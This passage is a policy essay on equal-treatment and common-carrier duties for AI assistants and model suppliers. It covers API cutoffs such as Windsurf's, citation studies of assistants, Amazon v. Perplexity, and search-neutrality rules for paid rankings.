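A ban on exclusive contracts is only loosely related to common carriage. It would have stopped the arrangement between Western Union and the Associated Press, but it doesn't require any company to serve others. A phone maker could still refuse ChatGPT because it disliked OpenAI.

Easy switching is somewhat closer to common carriage, and the telephone industry offers a precedent. After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, American local telephone companies had to let customers choose which company carried their ordinary long-distance calls. Many customers didn't choose, and at first many local companies left them with AT&T. In 1985 the FCC required local companies to divide those customers among the long-distance companies in proportion to the choices other customers had made. Nobody has imposed a similar rule on assistants. The rule worked for telephones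 because one long-distance call is much like another, but a user given an unfamiliar assistant at random might reasonably object.

Equal technical access comes much closer to common carriage. Google must serve every assistant that qualifies on the same terms as its own, and a regulator can often check this without judging the assistants' answers. The main difference is that Google's duty is stricter on price. A common carrier could charge a reasonable rate, but Google must provide the Android features for free. A zero price is easy to enforce and prevents Google from setting a fee that only large rivals could pay. Google also profits from Android in other ways.

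WhatsApp resembles a carrier more than Android does. It delivers the user's message, unchanged, to the recipient she chose. If that recipient is an assistant, WhatsApp does not have to decide what the assistant should answer. Courts might not call WhatsApp a common carrier under existing law, given the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Gmail, but a legislature could give it a carrier's duties without stretching the concept much.

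Under common-carrier principles, Meta could charge assistants something if it charged similar businesses in the same way. The Commission's order restores the earlier terms, under which replies to users' messages were free. If a travel agency's replies are still free, an assistant's should be too, unless Meta can show that they cost more to handle, as a railway would have to show for a crate that takes longer to load.

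## Developers' access to the underlying AI models

A start-up can get its assistant onto every Android phone and still depend on a competitor for its underlying model. Few start-ups can afford to train a leading model, so most rent one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. If a start-up builds a travel assistant on Claude, Anthropic is both its supplier and, through the Claude app, its competitor. Anthropic could slow the start-up's service, charge it more or cut it off.

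*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a law to stop companies that rent out foundation models from discriminating unjustly among similarly situated customers in access, speed, price or quality. The report, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, comes closer to classical common carriage than any other proposal for AI. Ramzanali put the idea to a US Senate subcommittee in July (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). He told the senators that Samuel Morse's telegraph company promised in 1846 to serve customers in order of arrival, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station".

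### The draft statute

The first of the draft's three parts is a general rule against unjust discrimination, modelled on Section 202 of the Communications Act. It covers prices and discounts, usage limits, speed, reliability, and which versions of a model a customer can get. It also applies when the provider owns a customer or has invested in one. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in the legal AI company Harvey, which gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups. Providers could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers did not discriminate unjustly.

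The second part bans particular practices. A provider could not bundle a model with products that aren't needed to use it, or favour its affiliates when computing capacity is short. It could not charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once. It also could not use confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

The third part would require providers to publish all their prices, their grounds for refusing service, and their policies on quality, including who gets priority.

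There are exceptions. A provider would not have to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on US sanctions or security lists, and it could always obey a law or a court order. Ramzanali and Rajan evidently also mean to let a provider refuse service to protect against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents, but the wording of this last exception is garbled. Read literally, it means only that the law does not require a provider to "protect against" them.

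The draft has other problems. It has no size threshold, so it would bind a three-person start-up as well as OpenAI. Its definition of a foundation model is broad enough to include a spam filter. Ramzanali and Rajan want the principle to cover a provider's own uses of its model, but the draft refers only to "customers" and "persons". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is arguably neither, because it is Anthropic's own product. A legislature could fix all of this, and Ramzanali and Rajan offer the text only as a blueprint.

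A more serious limit is that the draft includes Section 202's ban on discrimination but not Section 201's duty to serve on reasonable request and at reasonable prices. Requiring equal prices does little when a company is charging itself. If Anthropic charged Claude Code the same rate as an independent coding tool, the money would only move from one Anthropic account to another. Anthropic could then sell Claude Code for less than that rate, and the independent tool could not match that price for long. To prevent this, a regulator would have to examine costs and retail prices, as railway regulators did.

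### Windsurf and Cursor

Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose tool lets programmers write and review software with AI models. In April 2025 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. On May 5 the press reported that they had reached a deal. When Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month, Windsurf did not get direct access to it, although its competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot apparently did, according to The American Bazaar.

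On June 3, 2025, Windsurf, which Cognition later bought, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3 models, with less than a week's notice (Cognition, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025). Windsurf said it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". It bought some from other companies that host Claude, but not enough. Free users could then reach Claude only through their own Anthropic accounts, and some frustrated users left for competitors.

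Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. A spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a conference on June 5 that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned limited computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

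OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then collapsed. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reported on July 11 that Google was hiring Windsurf's chief executive and a small group of his staff. Cognition bought the rest of the company within days, and the announcement video included the line "we're friends with Anthropic again", quoted in VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*. By July 16 all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, ending a cutoff of about six weeks.

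Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic had another incentive, because Claude Code competed with Windsurf. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's involvement mattered more. Anthropic did not cut off Cursor, Devin or Copilot, which also competed with Claude Code. It restored Windsurf's access to Claude once OpenAI was no longer involved, although Windsurf was still a competitor.

They also say their rule would have prevented the cutoff. It probably would have, but the draft does not define "similarly situated", and Anthropic could argue that a company about to belong to OpenAI was not in the same position as Cursor. A railway could not refuse a farmer's wheat because a rival railway was buying the farm, but the wheat would not help the rival run trains. A model's answers can help to train a competing model, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to keep such data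 away from OpenAI. A contract forbidding such training would have been a milder solution, if Anthropic could enforce it.

OpenAI did something similar a year later. SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would withhold its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

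European law would not have helped Cursor much. The EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). The European Commission has also decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*).

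The two companies eventually settled the matter themselves. OpenAI let its own deadline pass and announced a new agreement on December 2. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes the terms, which give Cursor, now called Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and give OpenAI stronger protections over how others use its models' outputs. Contract terms were evidently enough to meet OpenAI's concerns. But SpaceX is an enormous company that had more than three months to bargain, whereas Windsurf had a few days.

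### Whether model supply is a bottleneck

A duty to supply is easiest to defend when customers have no alternative supplier. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so they deserve some caution. Even if they are accurate, the market has three large suppliers, none with a majority, and it changes quickly. OpenAI's share was 50% at the end of 2023.

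Windsurf had alternatives. It offered its users a discount on Gemini as soon as it lost Claude, and by November 2025 they could choose from more than 20 models, including some open-weight models, which developers can download and run themselves. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by months, and a supplier can't easily cut off a copy that a developer already has.

Many developers still pay for closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. The study found that closed models processed about 80% of the text there in mid-2025, although they cost around six times as much as open models and open models reached about 90% of their performance. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter's data, concludes that closed suppliers "retain pricing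 power for mission-critical applications".

Part of the reason may be that switching takes work. Developers fit their prompts, safeguards and workflows to one model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can affect which model performs best. Developers can still switch, however. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the open-weight model DeepSeek. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), developers on OpenRouter commonly use several models, while large enterprises probably switch more slowly.

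These findings suggest that closed models as a group are hard to replace, but they don't show that any single model is. Anthropic, for example, could cut Windsurf off only from Claude. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a short lead can do lasting damage. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which suppliers take turns in the lead and each can exploit its position for a few months. This is plausible for coding tools, whose users notice at once when the best model is missing, but less so for an assistant that finds hotels in Lyon, since a slightly older model will usually do.

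In his Senate testimony, Ramzanali relied less on market power. He argued that any provider that supplies start-ups and also competes with them has a conflict of interest, so the rule should bind all such providers, whichever leads the market. But a supermarket that sells its own brand of biscuits has the same conflict, and few people would impose common-carrier duties on it. Unless providers more clearly control a bottleneck, the evidence better supports a smaller duty, such as giving paying customers several months' notice before cutting them off. Such notice would have spared Windsurf much of the harm.

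### Choosing customers when capacity is short

Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity was probably real. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold. Fortune (2026) had reported in April that Anthropic seemed worse placed than other AI companies that were also short of capacity. This evidence dates from a year after the Windsurf cutoff, but Kaplan gave the same reason at the time.

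Under common-carrier duties, a ferry operator may turn passengers away when the ferry is full, but may not choose which ones based on who employs them. Morse's first-come rule had exceptions, including one for government messages in public emergencies. A model supplier short of capacity could cap every customer's use or cut it by the same proportion. It could also sell guaranteed capacity to anyone willing to sign a long contract, which would satisfy Anthropic's wish for lasting partnerships without singling out Windsurf for exclusion.

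Suppliers sometimes favour their partners in a shortage. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for advanced chips to serve an AI developer it had partnered with.

The supplier's own assistant is a harder case. Ramzanali and Rajan's principle seems to require that when Anthropic runs short of capacity, people who pay for the Claude app wait as long as people using a rival assistant built on Claude. Anthropic would then have less reason to rent its models to outsiders, and nothing in the draft clearly obliges it to. A legislature could let each supplier reserve a published share of capacity for its own products and require equal treatment in allocating the rest. Independent developers would get less than full equality, but they would know in advance how much capacity they were competing for.

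### Refusing dangerous users

A railway can usually identify the explosives it refuses to carry, but a model supplier often can't tell a security researcher from a criminal. The supplier therefore has to judge the risk for itself, and it can use a claim about risk to hide a commercial motive. Risk and commercial motive are difficult to separate in OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor. OpenAI cited a "new level of accountability" for a more capable model and Cursor's history of broken contracts, but Cursor's new owner was also a competitor.

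Under the draft, a supplier could probably refuse a customer with a history of broken contracts, because that history puts the customer in a different position from others. A regulator could test a supplier's safety reason for refusing without making its own estimate of the danger, by checking whether the supplier had published the condition beforehand and applied it to customers that were not rivals. It could also ask whether blocking certain requests would have been enough, without refusing the customer altogether.

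The draft leaves too little room for staged releases. Its general rule covers the "version availability" of models, so a supplier that gave a powerful new model only to vetted customers at first would have to defend the delay for others as reasonable. Such a delay could be a sensible precaution or a way to hold back a competitor. An explicit exception for staged releases, with entry criteria that any customer could try to meet, would protect sensible precautions and make abuse easier to spot.

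### Checking for equal supply

Equal access to a model is much easier to define than equal treatment in its answers. Two developers who buy the same service and send the same request should reach the same version of the model, at the same price and with a similar delay. The regulator does not need to judge the quality of the model's reply.

Outsiders can measure most differences in the service that developers receive. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that host open-weight models, using request logs, price lists, compatibility tests and continuous timing from late 2025. It finds that services sold under the same model name can differ in price, speed, reliability and even the variant of the model that runs. The study compares hosts, not the customers of one supplier, but an inspector could adapt its method by opening several accounts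 with one supplier and sending identical requests from each at the same moment. Because models can answer the same request differently each time, the inspector would need many requests to show that one customer was getting a weaker model.

Test accounts would not reveal how a supplier treats its own assistant, which need not use the public API, so the inspector would need the supplier's internal records. Large customers also negotiate their own terms, and OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with partners the size of SpaceX. A negotiated discount may be as legitimate as a railway's lower rate for a full wagon, or it may be a favour to a company in which the supplier has invested. If suppliers had to publish their discounts, as the draft requires, a start-up could at least see what its competitor pays and ask for the same terms.

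## Which sources an assistant uses and cites

A developer who rents a model is its supplier's customer. A newspaper usually has no contract with the company whose assistant uses its articles, so it is less obvious what equal treatment would mean for it. It could claim any of four things:

- eligibility, so that the assistant can find its pages on the same conditions as everyone else's
- selection by the same criteria as other eligible pages
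- credit, meaning a visible link whenever an answer uses its reporting
- payment on the same terms as other publishers

Eligibility is the easiest of these to enforce. Google and OpenAI already publish technical conditions for appearing in their results, and a regulator could put up test pages that meet those conditions and check whether the assistant ever finds the pages. But eligibility does little for a newspaper that the assistant never picks, and most of the research is about which sources assistants pick.

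### What three assistants cited

PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital platforms, worked with Arcep on the IMPACTIA study between February and September 2025. It sent 800 questions on politics, science, history and general knowledge to Mistral, Gemini and Perplexity through their APIs. It asked each service every question 20 times, and requested sources in half of those runs. The services gave about 200,000 citations. Arcep calls the services A, B and C without saying which is which.

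The citations covered 9,206 web domains, but the 185 most cited, or 2%, received more than 49% of the citations. Another 72% of the domains received ten or fewer each. Wikipedia was the most cited site in every subject, and homework-help sites were also cited often. Answers typically cited three to seven sources.

The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Encyclopedias and homework sites are designed to answer questions like "How do antibiotics fight infections?" Wikipedia covers nearly every such subject, whereas a medical site covers only a few. The totals would therefore be lopsided even if the services picked the best page every time. A question about current news, such as this week's strike in Lyon, might produce a very different list.

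Users had little influence over which sources the services selected, even when they asked for a particular kind. Two of the services cited sources almost every time without being asked, and the third did so only on request. More than 90% of the links worked, except on political questions. PEReN used another language model to judge whether the cited pages supported the answers, and found that they generally did, though less often on politics than on other topics.

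PEReN also put the questions to Google Search and compared the services' citations with Google's top five results. Between 19% and 32% of the sources matched. PEReN did not measure how varied Google's own results were, and the low overlap does not show whether they were more or less varied than the services' citations, because two lists can have little in common and still be equally varied.

### Comparisons with Google

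*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found even less overlap. It compared the domains each assistant cited with those in Google's top ten for 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services, including hotels. It measured overlap as the number of shared domains divided by the number of different domains on the two lists combined, so two lists of ten that share two domains would score 2/18, or 11%. The average was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. GPT-4o shared no domains with Google on more than half of the requests.

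Gemini's score is striking because the researchers had connected it to Google Search. A high Google ranking evidently doesn't guarantee that Gemini will cite a website.

Some of the difference comes from assistants using some types of site more than others. In a separate set of 300 questions about consumer electronics, forums and other social sites made up 34% of Google's results, but 8% of GPT-4o's sources and 1% of Claude's. If Claude applies the same preference to every forum, it puts forums as a group at a disadvantage without treating one forum worse than another, though a forum's owner might still call this bias.

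In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, every evening for a week in May 2025. They ran the same topics through Google News as a baseline, which IMPACTIA lacks.

| System | Average number of outlets per topic | Different sites over the whole week |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 19.8 | 291 |
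| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 | 117 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | 157 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 11.1 | 127 |

The difference per topic was statistically significant for Claude and GPT-4o-Mini but not for Gemini. Only GPT-4o-Mini's results were spread significantly less evenly across outlets than Google News's. The researchers asked their questions in English from the United States and left out local news, so their results may not apply to a regional paper in France. The companies have since replaced all three models.

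Despite their narrower selection, all three models chose more reliable outlets than Google News, according to Wikipedia editors' ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating site, rated GPT-4o-Mini's outlets as more reliable than Google News's, Claude's as slightly less reliable and Gemini's as about the same.

Google's AI summaries do not seem to rely more heavily on the top few sites than its standard results do. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the sources in the summaries and 17% of those in standard results. News sites supplied 5% of each. So the evidence that AI narrows the range of sources is mixed and varies by product and subject.

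### Telling discrimination from concentration

A concentrated list of sources doesn't show that an assistant discriminates, because the thousands of sites it rarely cites mostly aren't comparable to Wikipedia. They may have fewer pages, cover fewer subjects or block the assistant's crawler. Spreading citations over many newspapers doesn't rule out discrimination either, since the assistant could still demote one because its owner had sued.

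Contracts are a better place to look, since a company that has paid for a newspaper's content has a reason to show it. IMPACTIA tested this with questions about current affairs. When the questions didn't ask for a particular outlet, the three services gave between 0% and 3% of their citations to media partners. When the questions asked for a partner's site, the share rose to 12% for service C, 5.9% for B and 3.5% for A. PEReN drew no firm conclusion, because some of the agreements might not have taken effect yet or might have covered other products. The charts in the appendix's section on partnerships show only how many links worked.

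Those percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the services would have cited the same outlets without signed agreements. Three per cent could be high for a small magazine but low for a national daily. The percentages do suggest that the services largely ignored users' requests for a specific newspaper.

Minici and colleagues found a pattern closer to favouritism in GPT-4o-Mini, an OpenAI model. It ranked 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its results. Both differences were statistically significant.

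This is a reason for suspicion, but there are innocent explanations. Partners let OpenAI use their articles, while some of their competitors block OpenAI's crawler, so the model may have had more partner articles to choose from. GPT-4o-Mini also leaned towards outlets with high ratings for factual reporting, and OpenAI may have signed deals with many of those. A contract didn't guarantee prominence either. The Guardian's owner announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, yet three months later The Guardian was one of the papers that the models gave less prominence than Google News did.

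A convincing test would compare publishers that differ in little except the contract. For example, two Lyon newspapers might print the same news agency's report on the rail strike within minutes of each other and both let the crawler in, though only one has a deal. An assistant that ignored contracts should not consistently favour the partner across several hundred such pairs, after adjusting for the papers' reputations. Researchers could also track a newspaper's share of citations before and after it signs, alongside similar papers that don't sign. A jump on the day the contract begins would be unlikely to come from better journalism. An inspector with access to the company's records could look directly for an instruction or a ranking weight that favours partners.

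The company might still have a defence. If it is allowed to use one paper's whole article but only a short extract from the other's, the first article is more useful to it. It would then matter whether the second paper could have had the same contract.

### What a citation is worth

Pew's study also shows how little traffic a link may bring. Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, in March 2025 and examined 68,879 of their Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after seeing a summary (26% against 16%).

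Since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, a newspaper that was one of three sources cited might expect roughly one visit for every 300 views of the summary.

The gap between 8% and 15% probably overstates the summaries' effect, because Pew compared different searches and did not run an experiment. Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, and people who type a question may be more likely to want a quick fact and leave. Arcep cites the study as evidence that chatbot users find the written answer sufficient, but Pew studied only Google's search pages and did not ask people why they hadn't clicked.

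A right to be credited is still worth having, because it lets readers check the answer and costs the assistant's maker almost nothing. But credit would not pay a reporter to find out which trains will run on Thursday, so publishers care more about contracts.

### Paying publishers on equal terms

AI companies have negotiated with publishers one at a time. A deal may let the company train models on a newspaper's archive, use its current articles in answers, or both. The answers may then link to the paper. According to Arcep, some in the industry say AI companies refuse to negotiate with several publishers in the same country or with the industry as a whole. Some publishers also refuse to deal with AI companies. The New York Times instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023.

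Arcep worries that AI companies can play publishers off against one another, and that the effects may build up. A newspaper with a contract may appear in more answers and become better known, while one without a contract loses readers and has less to bargain with next time. The bargaining problem exists whether or not contracts affect citations, because a large newspaper group can refuse a bad offer, while a regional daily may never receive any offer.

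France already has a rule for a similar situation. The Bichet law of 1947 regulates the distribution of newspapers and magazines, and it now also covers digital newsstands, which offer titles from many publishers. These newsstands must carry any political and general news title whose publisher asks them to, on reasonable and non-discriminatory technical and financial terms. The rule aims to protect pluralism, so it does not extend to other titles, such as cookery magazines.

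Arcep would model a framework on this rule for agreements between AI services and news publishers. Each side would give the other access to what it has, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Arcep does not propose wording for the framework.

A digital newsstand is much closer to a common carrier than an assistant is. The reader picks a title and gets the publisher's own pages, and the newsstand can add another title without removing one. The same article of the Bichet law separately requires news aggregators to be transparent about their algorithms. Aggregators resemble assistants more closely because they use algorithms to sort extracts from articles. Arcep would like assistants also to explain how they process, prioritise and cite news titles. French law requires equal terms where a service carries whole newspapers, and transparency where it selects from them. The same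 division would suit assistants, with equal terms for contracts and transparency for answers.

A company could offer every publisher the same terms without paying each the same amount. It could publish a rate for each article it uses, and a national daily would earn more than a Lyon paper because the assistant used it more. That would be easy to check, but it would give the company a reason to prefer free sources, including ministry press releases and propaganda. A flat fee based on the size of a newsroom would avoid this, though someone would have to decide what each newsroom was worth. An AI company might also respond to a duty to license from every publisher by licensing from none, unless copyright law required it to pay for what it used. A duty to pay every news publisher in France could ruin a start-up, so the rule would also need a size threshold.

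### Whether publishers owe access in return

If AI companies had to offer all newspapers the same terms, they could reasonably ask whether newspapers should do the same for them. Websites can currently turn away any crawler they like, mainly through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may read which pages. The format was first proposed in 1994. Crawlers identify themselves by name, but only custom requires them to use their real names or obey the file. Arcep reports that some AI crawlers ignore it and that some have overloaded the sites they visit.

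Blocking complicates the publishers' first two claims. An assistant doesn't discriminate against a newspaper by failing to cite pages that the newspaper has blocked it from reading. A duty could still protect a site from losing its place in search results in retaliation for refusing to let a model train on its articles.

The argument for a duty on publishers is that it would help new AI companies compete. The first AI companies gathered much of the web before anyone objected, but many sites now block AI companies or charge them for access. If the large publishers sold only to OpenAI and Google, new assistants would give worse answers no matter how good their models were. The Supreme Court considered a similar restriction on the supply of news in an antitrust case, *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). It ruled against the Associated Press's by-laws, which let member newspapers keep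 their local competitors out of the cooperative.

However, a single Lyon newspaper is not as hard to replace as the Associated Press was for many papers. The newspaper may also have good reasons to refuse an assistant, for example if the assistant garbles its reporting. A ban on exclusive contracts would remove most of the danger. A newspaper could still refuse every AI company or set its own price, but OpenAI could not pay it to refuse a start-up.

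Pay-per-crawl could make that price public. Cloudflare, which provides security and other infrastructure to about 20% of the world's websites, has been testing a version of it. When a crawler requests a page, the site returns a standard but rarely used web code, 402 ("Payment Required"), along with the publisher's price. If the crawler's owner accepts, Cloudflare handles the payment and the crawler gets the page. A posted price that anyone can pay looks much like a railway's tariff, and a start-up could buy access without negotiating with each publisher. The code doesn't require a site to charge every crawler the same price, though a law could. The system also depends on companies identifying their crawlers honestly.

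### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting since 2025 over an assistant that did not identify itself. The assistant, part of Perplexity's Comet browser, can shop for the user. It sends screenshots of the browser's contents to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to add the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

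Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. She saw strong evidence that the assistant entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

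The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the tool's help, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. According to Retail Insight Network, the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and set no general principle for AI agents. In September the court rejected another request from Amazon, leaving in place an opinion that said an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

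The court held that Perplexity had probably not broken an anti-hacking law, but it did not require Amazon to serve assistants. Amazon then blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, on September 20. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that both moves rely on contract, because Amazon's customers have agreed to conditions of use that exclude unauthorised agents.

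Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their choice whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. This objection is more commercial than the others, because Amazon uses those pages to influence what people buy.

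A shopping agent has a stronger claim to access a website than a crawler does, because it does what its user is already entitled to do by hand. A crawler copies a newspaper's article so that an assistant can serve it to other people. Amazon is still right that agents should identify themselves, because a store can't otherwise investigate fraud or limit a program that causes problems. Perplexity's refusal to identify its agent is also understandable, because Amazon had announced it would block the agent.

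Amazon also has its own assistant, Alexa, so an unlimited right to refuse other companies' agents would let it reserve automated shopping in its store for itself. A legislature could address both problems by requiring agents to identify themselves and requiring any large store that admits one assistant, including its own, to admit others that meet the same security conditions. A small shop with no assistant could still refuse all outside agents.

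## What equal treatment means when answers are ranked

Even if an assistant can reach every hotel's website, it has to name one hotel first. Ranking means treating options unequally, so a duty of equal treatment must specify the acceptable reasons for ranking one option above another. Legal scholars debated this issue for search engines long before ChatGPT, under the name "search neutrality".

### The search neutrality debate

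The law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale made an early case for regulating search engines in *Federal Search Commission?* (2008). Their strongest argument was that competition can't punish favouritism that users don't notice. A diner who gets a bad meal can go elsewhere next time, but someone searching for a hotel rarely learns which pages the search engine pushed down, or why. The owner of a demoted site notices, but can't make other people switch search engines. Bracha and Pasquale recognised that publishing a ranking formula would help spammers and competitors, so they favoured letting a public body examine it in confidence.

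Pasquale repeated part of this argument in testimony to the US House Judiciary Committee. He argued that search companies, which were campaigning for net neutrality, should accept "precisely the types of common carrier obligations" they wanted imposed on telephone and cable companies. A December 2009 op-ed in The New York Times also called for both net neutrality and search neutrality, and complained that Google put its own maps and weather reports at the top of its results. *Search Neutrality ≠ Net Neutrality* (2009), a reply published within days, agreed that both campaigns wanted fair competition but rejected the analogy between them.

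The best-known critic is another law professor, James Grimmelmann, whose *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) goes through the meanings people had given the phrase and rejects each of them. Search Engine Land's *Deconstructing “Search Neutrality”* lists these meanings, starting with equality, under which a search engine would not differentiate among websites at all, and objectivity, under which some results are correct and others incorrect.

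Grimmelmann's strongest argument is that search has no correct answer to measure a ranking against. A search engine has to guess what many different people want from a few words each. A regulator would need an objective standard, and any standard would impose on users an idea of the "right" results that they hadn't chosen. He also thought neutrality rules would help the wrong people, because website owners compete hard for visitors, sometimes dishonestly, and users rely on search engines for protection. Matt Cutts, who ran Google's anti-spam team, quoted this point with approval in *An interesting essay on search neutrality*. He had an interest in the matter, but he also knew a lot about dishonest websites.

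Manne and Wright, two antitrust scholars, objected that people were designing remedies for biased rankings before anyone had shown that the bias came from a market failure or did serious harm.

Grimmelmann is right that nobody can say what the correct order of Lyon's hotels is, but that doesn't answer Bracha and Pasquale's worry. If an assistant moves a hotel up the list because the hotel pays, the hotel is no more likely to be what the traveller wants. One can object to ranking it higher for that reason without knowing the correct order. Grimmelmann later moved in this direction himself. *Speech Engines* describes search engines as advisers to their users, rather than as conduits for websites or as editors, and people expect an adviser to have opinions about hotels but not to take money from one of them.

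### Four possible rules

A legislature that wanted equal treatment in rankings could choose among at least four rules:

- **Equal exposure.** Every eligible option gets the same share of the top places.
- **Same criteria.** The assistant scores every option by the same method.
- **No weight for ownership or payment.** The method may use anything about the options except who owns them and what they pay.
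- **Disclosure of payment.** The assistant may favour options that pay, but must tell the user.

An invented example shows how these rules differ. Suppose an assistant gives each of three hotels in Lyon a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the traveller's request. The hotels pay the assistant's maker a commission on each booking. The maker adds 0.3 times the commission rate to each relevance score and ranks the hotels by the total.

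| Hotel | Relevance | Commission | Total score | Place by relevance | Place by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0% | 0.820 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.80 | 5% | 0.815 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.79 | 15% | 0.835 | 3 | 1 |

Hotel C moves from last to first. Hotel B ends up last even though it pays a commission, because C pays more.

Even a small weight on commission can have this effect. C trails A by 0.03 in relevance and pays a commission of 0.15, so it overtakes A once the weight exceeds 0.2. A hotel with a relevance of only 0.20 could not reach the top at a weight of 0.3 even if it paid the whole room price as commission. Payment therefore matters most among good hotels that are nearly tied. The traveller gets a decent room and has no reason to complain, and Hotel A loses bookings without being able to tell why.

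#### Same criteria and zero weight

Requiring the same criteria for all doesn't prevent this. The maker used one formula for all three hotels, and A could have paid 15% too. The requirement is worth having because it would stop a company from penalising slow websites while exempting its own, but it would still allow a company to sell places in the ranking to everyone on equal terms.

A ban on giving weight to payment does catch it. An inspector can set the commission weight to zero and rerun the ranking. C drops back to third place, which shows the commission's effect without requiring the inspector to decide whether A is the better hotel. A regulator could therefore define a ranking as neutral if removing all information about ownership and payment would leave the order unchanged.

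A ranking that is neutral in this sense can still be bad, for example if it puts too much weight on photographs of the lobby. Payment can also still affect it indirectly. Suppose the maker sets the commission weight to zero but adds 0.04 for any hotel the traveller can book without leaving the assistant, and only B and C have connected their booking systems. B now scores 0.84, C 0.83 and A 0.82, so A is last. The bonus may reflect what travellers want, since many would like to book in one step. But if connecting requires a commission, the bonus rewards hotels for paying. A regulator would have to ask whether A could connect on fair terms without paying for its place, and whether the size of the bonus roughly matches what the convenience is worth to travellers.

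A company can also hide a commission in the relevance score. Modern ranking systems learn from past behaviour, so a company could train its system to predict profitable bookings and call the result relevance. The system would then have no separate commission weight to set to zero. The inspector would need to know what the system had learned to predict, as well as which facts about each hotel it received.

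#### Disclosure and equal exposure

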